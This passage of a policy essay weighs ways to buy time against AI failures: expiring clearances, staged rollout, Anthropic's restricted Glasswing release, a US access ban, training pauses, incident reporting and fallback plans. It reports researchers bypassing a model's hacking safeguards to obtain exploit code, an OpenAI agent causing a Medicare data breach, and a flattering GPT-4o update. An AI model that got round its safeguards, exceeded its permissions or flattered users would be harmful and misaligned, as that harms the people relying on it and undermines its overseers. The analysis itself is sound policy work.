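| Invented citations | Yes, by looking up the case | No | No, but each developer could improve its own tool | Courts, opponents and clients |

Invented citations are the easiest of these failures to trace, since anyone with access to court records can check one in minutes, yet they have persisted the longest. A judge can punish the person who filed one but cannot stop other litigants from relying on a chatbot. Quick discovery was of limited use until better models began to make the mistake less often, because thousands of people had to change their habits separately.

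Controlling every copy of a product did not guarantee a quick fix either. Character.AI could have ended open-ended chats for minors long before November 2025, but it had no permit that an official could suspend, and it earned money from keeping people on the app. The DMV could halt Cruise without first proving in court what the company should have done differently, whereas the families had to sue Character.AI. Cruise then lost business every day until it satisfied the regulator, while Character.AI could keep operating during the litigation.

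The comparison with Cruise is not entirely fair to Character.AI. A video of a car dragging a pedestrian leaves little doubt about the danger, but a teenager's suicide can have many causes, and a regulator might reasonably have wanted more evidence before banning an app. Lesser measures needed less evidence, though, and the company could have offered suicide-prevention resources from the start, whether or not its chatbots had contributed to any death.

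The longest delays occurred where responsibility was divided or where the people able to act did not bear the harm. People's dependence on the product explains little of the delay in any of these cases. Hospitals had treated sepsis before Epic's tool existed, and lawyers could always look up citations themselves. As with leaded petrol in 1925, there was time to act while the product was still easy to give up.

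The sample probably makes society look quicker to act than it usually is. Each of these failures attracted journalists, researchers or lawyers, and the publicity pressured somebody to respond. Epic's tool came under scrutiny because a university hospital had the records and staff to test it. A similar fault in a less common tool, used mainly by small hospitals, might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

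## Can policy lengthen the window, and at what cost?

In most of these cases, people had time to act but didn't. Governments and companies can try to create more time or make better use of the time they have. Their policies differ in which part of the timing condition they change.

| Aim | Instruments | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Later or narrower release | Approval before sale, clearances that lapse, staged rollout, restricted access | More failures found before wide use |
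| Slower development | Training delays, waiting periods | More time to study each model before the next |
| Faster discovery | Incident-reporting duties | Shorter discovery and response lags |
| Later dependence | Fallback staff, exit plans, ways to switch a system off | A longer window |

### Approval, expiry and staged rollout

Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, proposed requiring developers to prove AI models safe before release, as drug companies do with medicines. The evidence that careful review protected American patients gives this idea some support. But a drug trial tests one product for one disease, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and its developer may replace it within months. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) add in *The Next Mythos Moments* that licensing could hold back innovation, and that a check at release misses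 dangers from models that companies use only internally. The agent in the Medicare breach was used only internally.

A regulator could instead grant clearances that lapse unless the developer supplies evidence from real use. The European Union does this with some medicines, granting conditional approval for one year at a time. The main advantage is that the developer no longer benefits when evidence is delayed. Epic's sepsis tool stayed in use for years while nobody outside the company had tested it on a large scale. If hospitals had lost permission to use it after 12 months without such a test, somebody would have had a strong reason to run one.

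However, the clearance has to expire before hospitals come to rely on the tool so heavily that they can't work without it, because a regulator will then hesitate to let the clearance lapse. Drug companies have often been late with the trials they promised in return for accelerated approval, and the FDA has usually left their drugs on sale in the meantime.

Staged rollout requires less of regulators because nobody has to decide in advance whether a product is safe. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses and people recognise it at once. A developer that allows 1,000 uses, then 10,000, then 100,000 can expect an average of 1.1 failures across the three stages and has about a 67% chance of seeing at least one. Releasing the product immediately for 10 million uses would produce about 100 failures. But a staged rollout reveals only what somebody measures, as OpenAI found with its flattering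 GPT-4o update.

### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic tried a very narrow release of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automatic tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

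Anthropic expected criminals to have similar tools before long, so it kept the model from the public. To put defenders ahead of attackers, it gave access to 11 large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic called the project Glasswing and offered them up to $100 million of free use.

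Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the project's first weeks, reports that about 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteer maintainers. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 91% were real and 62% were both real and serious.

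Repairs were much slower. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many reports were recent, and the industry's convention allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Later figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard and ledger, which the security company VulnCheck has checked repeatedly. The table combines VulnCheck's counts from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026).

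| Flaws in open-source software | Around the end of August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |

These figures understate the repairs. Garrity noted that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws when the ledger listed 202, and that Anthropic updated the ledger only occasionally. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that the figures omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. The model also overstates the flaws' severity. Where both ratings were available, it rated 91.5% of flaws as serious, while maintainers rated 51.3% as serious.

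Even so, the backlog is large. Reviewers had checked 5,008 possible flaws by 26 August and 6,376 by 2 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). They were checking about 20 a day, while the model was finding more than 170. At 20 a day, reviewers would need more than four years to check the existing backlog.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that human checking is the bottleneck. The service offers free scans to projects that ask for them. VulnCheck objects that this leaves the checking to maintainers. It reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, concluded that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

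Glasswing therefore greatly shortened the discovery lag but left much of the response lag in place. Companies that own their code and employ engineers to repair it gained most from the head start. Business customers using a weaker public model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own software.

### An order, a ban and a reversal

The US government changed course several times in response to Mythos. President Trump backed away from an expected order in May over concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), then signed a voluntary scheme on 2 June.

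Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency decides which models have dangerous enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. It expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

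On 9 June Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had extensive safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners.

Three days later the government barred all foreign nationals from using either form, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company cut off everyone because it could not check its customers' nationality, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that officials also held back OpenAI's latest model.

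The ban followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If so, the ban kept little from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that government researchers agreed the model's safeguards were very strong.

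The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the decision. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, but the filter also interrupted more harmless programming work.

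The ban showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours. Fable 5 was three days old, and customers could fall back on Anthropic's earlier models, so few people can have depended on it. Withdrawing it after a year would have been far more disruptive. The order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it to find flaws, which hindered some of the work that the extra time was meant for.

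Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical evidence. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that, without clear rules, a developer that found dangerous biological abilities in its next model might hesitate to tell officials, who would then lose time to prepare. A ban intended to provide more time could therefore lengthen the discovery lag for the next danger.

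### How long is the head start?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when the most advanced models gain a capability and when almost anyone can use it. The buffer always ends, because the cost of reproducing a capability falls quickly once one developer has achieved it. Toner writes that a capability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. Keeping such a capability from criminals indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive controls on more and more people.

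Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a dangerous capability, and researchers can forecast it earlier, so that defensive work starts sooner. In either case the buffer is useful only if

time needed to build defences < time until attackers have the capability.

Estimates of how long other developers will take to build comparable models vary. Kapoor and Narayanan, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, estimate a few months at most. In June 2026, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Some of them might release their models without safeguards.

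For software, a few months could be enough. If maintainers use their full 90 days to repair a flaw and users take another 45 to install the patch, the process takes four and a half months. That would fit within a six-month buffer, but only for flaws that maintainers hear about in the first six weeks. Most of the flaws that Mythos found in open-source code had not reached a human reviewer after seven months.

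Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks may have been enough for defenders of important software, and they cite Mozilla and the security company Palo Alto Networks. This is plausible for companies of that kind, but much less so for a volunteer project or a hospital that installs updates late.

Biological threats are harder still to prepare for, because vaccines, disease surveillance and stockpiles of protective equipment take years to put in place, and a population cannot be immunized as quickly as software can be patched. Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore argue that governments have to begin preparing before a dangerous model exists. Toner made the same point about timing, and thought the buffer had already begun because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats.

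Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and users can strip out its safeguards. Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore want the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, to develop ways of assessing open models on the assumption that their safeguards will fail. Without such tests, officials might see a complete ban as their only option.

Kapoor and Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience, a system's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They point out that governments dealt with computer worms through better software and patching, without restricting access to computers. For biology, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help against attackers whether or not they used AI.

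Kapoor and Narayanan judge restrictions by three criteria: whether a restriction rests on harms that have not yet happened, whether it burdens people who are not responsible for them, and whether it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification has to be. All three fit the June ban fairly well. Voluntary testing before release does much better, and they accept that it could give defenders useful time.

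Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with Toner less than their titles suggest, since Toner also rejects permanent restriction and wants defences built across society. A harder objection to both is that resilience has its own long response lag. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it needs many agencies and organisations to work together, which the US government does poorly. Glasswing had money, willing partners and an excellent tool, and still produced reports faster than volunteers could deal with them. More money for the people who check and repair open-source code would probably have added more protection than another month of restricted access.

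Toner acknowledges that the strategy could fail if several new threats arrive at once, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that are already public much more dangerous. The strategy is also not meant for AI systems that escape human control, a problem people have no comparable experience with.

### Slowing the next model

Companies can also slow the development of new models. In November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. In a statement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading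 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project's median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive only 2 to 3 days later as a result (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), though the group thought this was slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

If Anthropic used the six weeks to protect the model from theft or to find a fault in its training methods, the delay could be worthwhile even though dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether it used the time in these ways.

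Anthropic also promised that, for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making later models more capable. This is meant to slow the loop in which AI helps build better AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, also recommends a waiting period required by law, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

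| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
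| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |

These are Lifland's medians, and they assume that the waits apply throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Researchers lose little during each wait because they can keep using the previous AI system, which is almost as good. The two sets of estimates are not independent, and real AI progress may not follow the forecasting model.

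Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and would prefer to stop. Lifland also wants a much longer slowdown, but sees value in practising the technique. A company that has learned to keep a new model out of its own research for two weeks will find it easier to do so for three months.

A leading developer can use its advantage to spend more time on safety, which Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, calls "burning a lead." But it gains only as much time as its lead provides. Beyond that, rivals reach the same dangers first unless they slow down too. Mutual restraint may then be stable if each side believes the other will keep to it, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two rival firms.

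Many people in the industry want governments to make that possible. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Carlsmith supports preparing such tools but warns that international controls could concentrate power. A poorly designed slowdown could also help authoritarian governments catch up, or lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended.

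### Reporting duties and postponed rules

Finding failures faster has a smaller downside than slowing development, because it does not keep useful products from anyone. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. New York and California have also passed laws on such models (Pillsbury, 2026). California's law requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's generally allows 72 hours.

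In the Medicare breach, a 15-day limit, if it had applied, would have brought OpenAI's warning to the Australian agency forward by at least two weeks, but it would not have shortened the time before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done. A duty to search the logs regularly would have addressed that delay, and Anthropic's first search took only a day.

These laws also leave gaps. California's law mainly covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach might not have counted. Reports go to officials, who may not warn other users of the same system. If a report on a failure in California stays confidential, a hospital in Ohio cannot learn from it.

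The European Union is postponing its broader rules for high-risk AI. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, would have applied them from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring, credit and education, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

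The first of these postponements is 16 months long. If adoption among European firms started at 25% and grew at the recent American pace, it would reach about 39% in that time. Companies that adopt AI in the meantime will choose suppliers, retrain staff and redesign their work before the rules apply. Correcting a bad choice will then cost them more, and they will have a reason to lobby for weaker rules. But if the rules had applied on the earlier date without usable standards, they might have produced paperwork and little safety.

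### Keeping a way out

One of the AI Act's postponed rules directly concerns dependence. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can ignore their output or stop them. This control is necessary, but it achieves little if nobody can do the work once the system is off, or if people then do it less well than before, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests they may.

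In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration noticed that pilots were making more errors when they flew by hand, and it encouraged airlines to have them fly by hand more often in suitable conditions. Hospitals could likewise have doctors do some of their work without AI and track the results, which would also maintain a comparison group.

Organisations also need a plan for replacing a supplier. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to have exit strategies for outside technology services that support critical functions. A written plan may be out of date or wrong, so working without the service for a day is a better test. The Fable 5 ban was an unplanned test of switching models, but not of working without AI, because other models stayed available.

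Measures like these help whether the problem turns out to be a security flaw, a biased decision or a supplier's bankruptcy, so nobody has to predict how an AI system will fail. But each organisation pays for its own fallback, while competitors may save money by doing without one. A firm under pressure will be tempted to dismiss its spare staff, so a common requirement is likely to work better than voluntary restraint.

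### The price of waiting

A delay also keeps useful AI from people who would benefit, as launch lags did with new drugs. One of the best recent measurements of such a benefit comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026). This Swedish trial of about 106,000 women attending breast cancer screening compared radiologists who used AI with the usual practice of having two radiologists read each scan.

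Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not increase false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, though this could have been due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to an ecancer report of January 2026.

Among 1,000 screened women with breast cancer, the AI-supported method would find about 67 more cases at screening. A country with 5,000 such women a year would miss about 335 earlier diagnoses for every year it waited to adopt it. The number of lives lost would be smaller, because some of those women would do equally well with a later diagnosis, and screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused harm.

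We know what was lost by waiting only because researchers ran the Swedish trial. Before the results, a health service could not know whether it was delaying a better test or avoiding a worse one. The women joined the trial in 2021 and 2022, and the researchers then had to wait for cancers that appeared between screenings. Half of the women received AI-supported screening and the other half served as the comparison group, which is a much better use of a delay than having everyone wait while nobody collects evidence.

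Regulators could also have cleared the method in steps. The interim results appeared in 2023, more than two years before the final ones, and suggested that the method was safe enough to extend to more clinics. A clearance that expired unless the final results followed would have let more women benefit in the meantime and kept researchers under pressure to finish.

Keeping the ability to withdraw an AI tool if it fails can also harm patients. Suppose a clinic has one scan in five read by two radiologists without AI, so that its doctors stay in practice. On the Swedish figures, the saving in reading work would fall from 44% to about 35%, and screening would detect about 79.2% of cancers instead of 80.5%. That means roughly 13 later diagnoses for every 1,000 women with cancer. The clinic could reduce this harm by having radiologists practise on old scans whose outcomes are already known.
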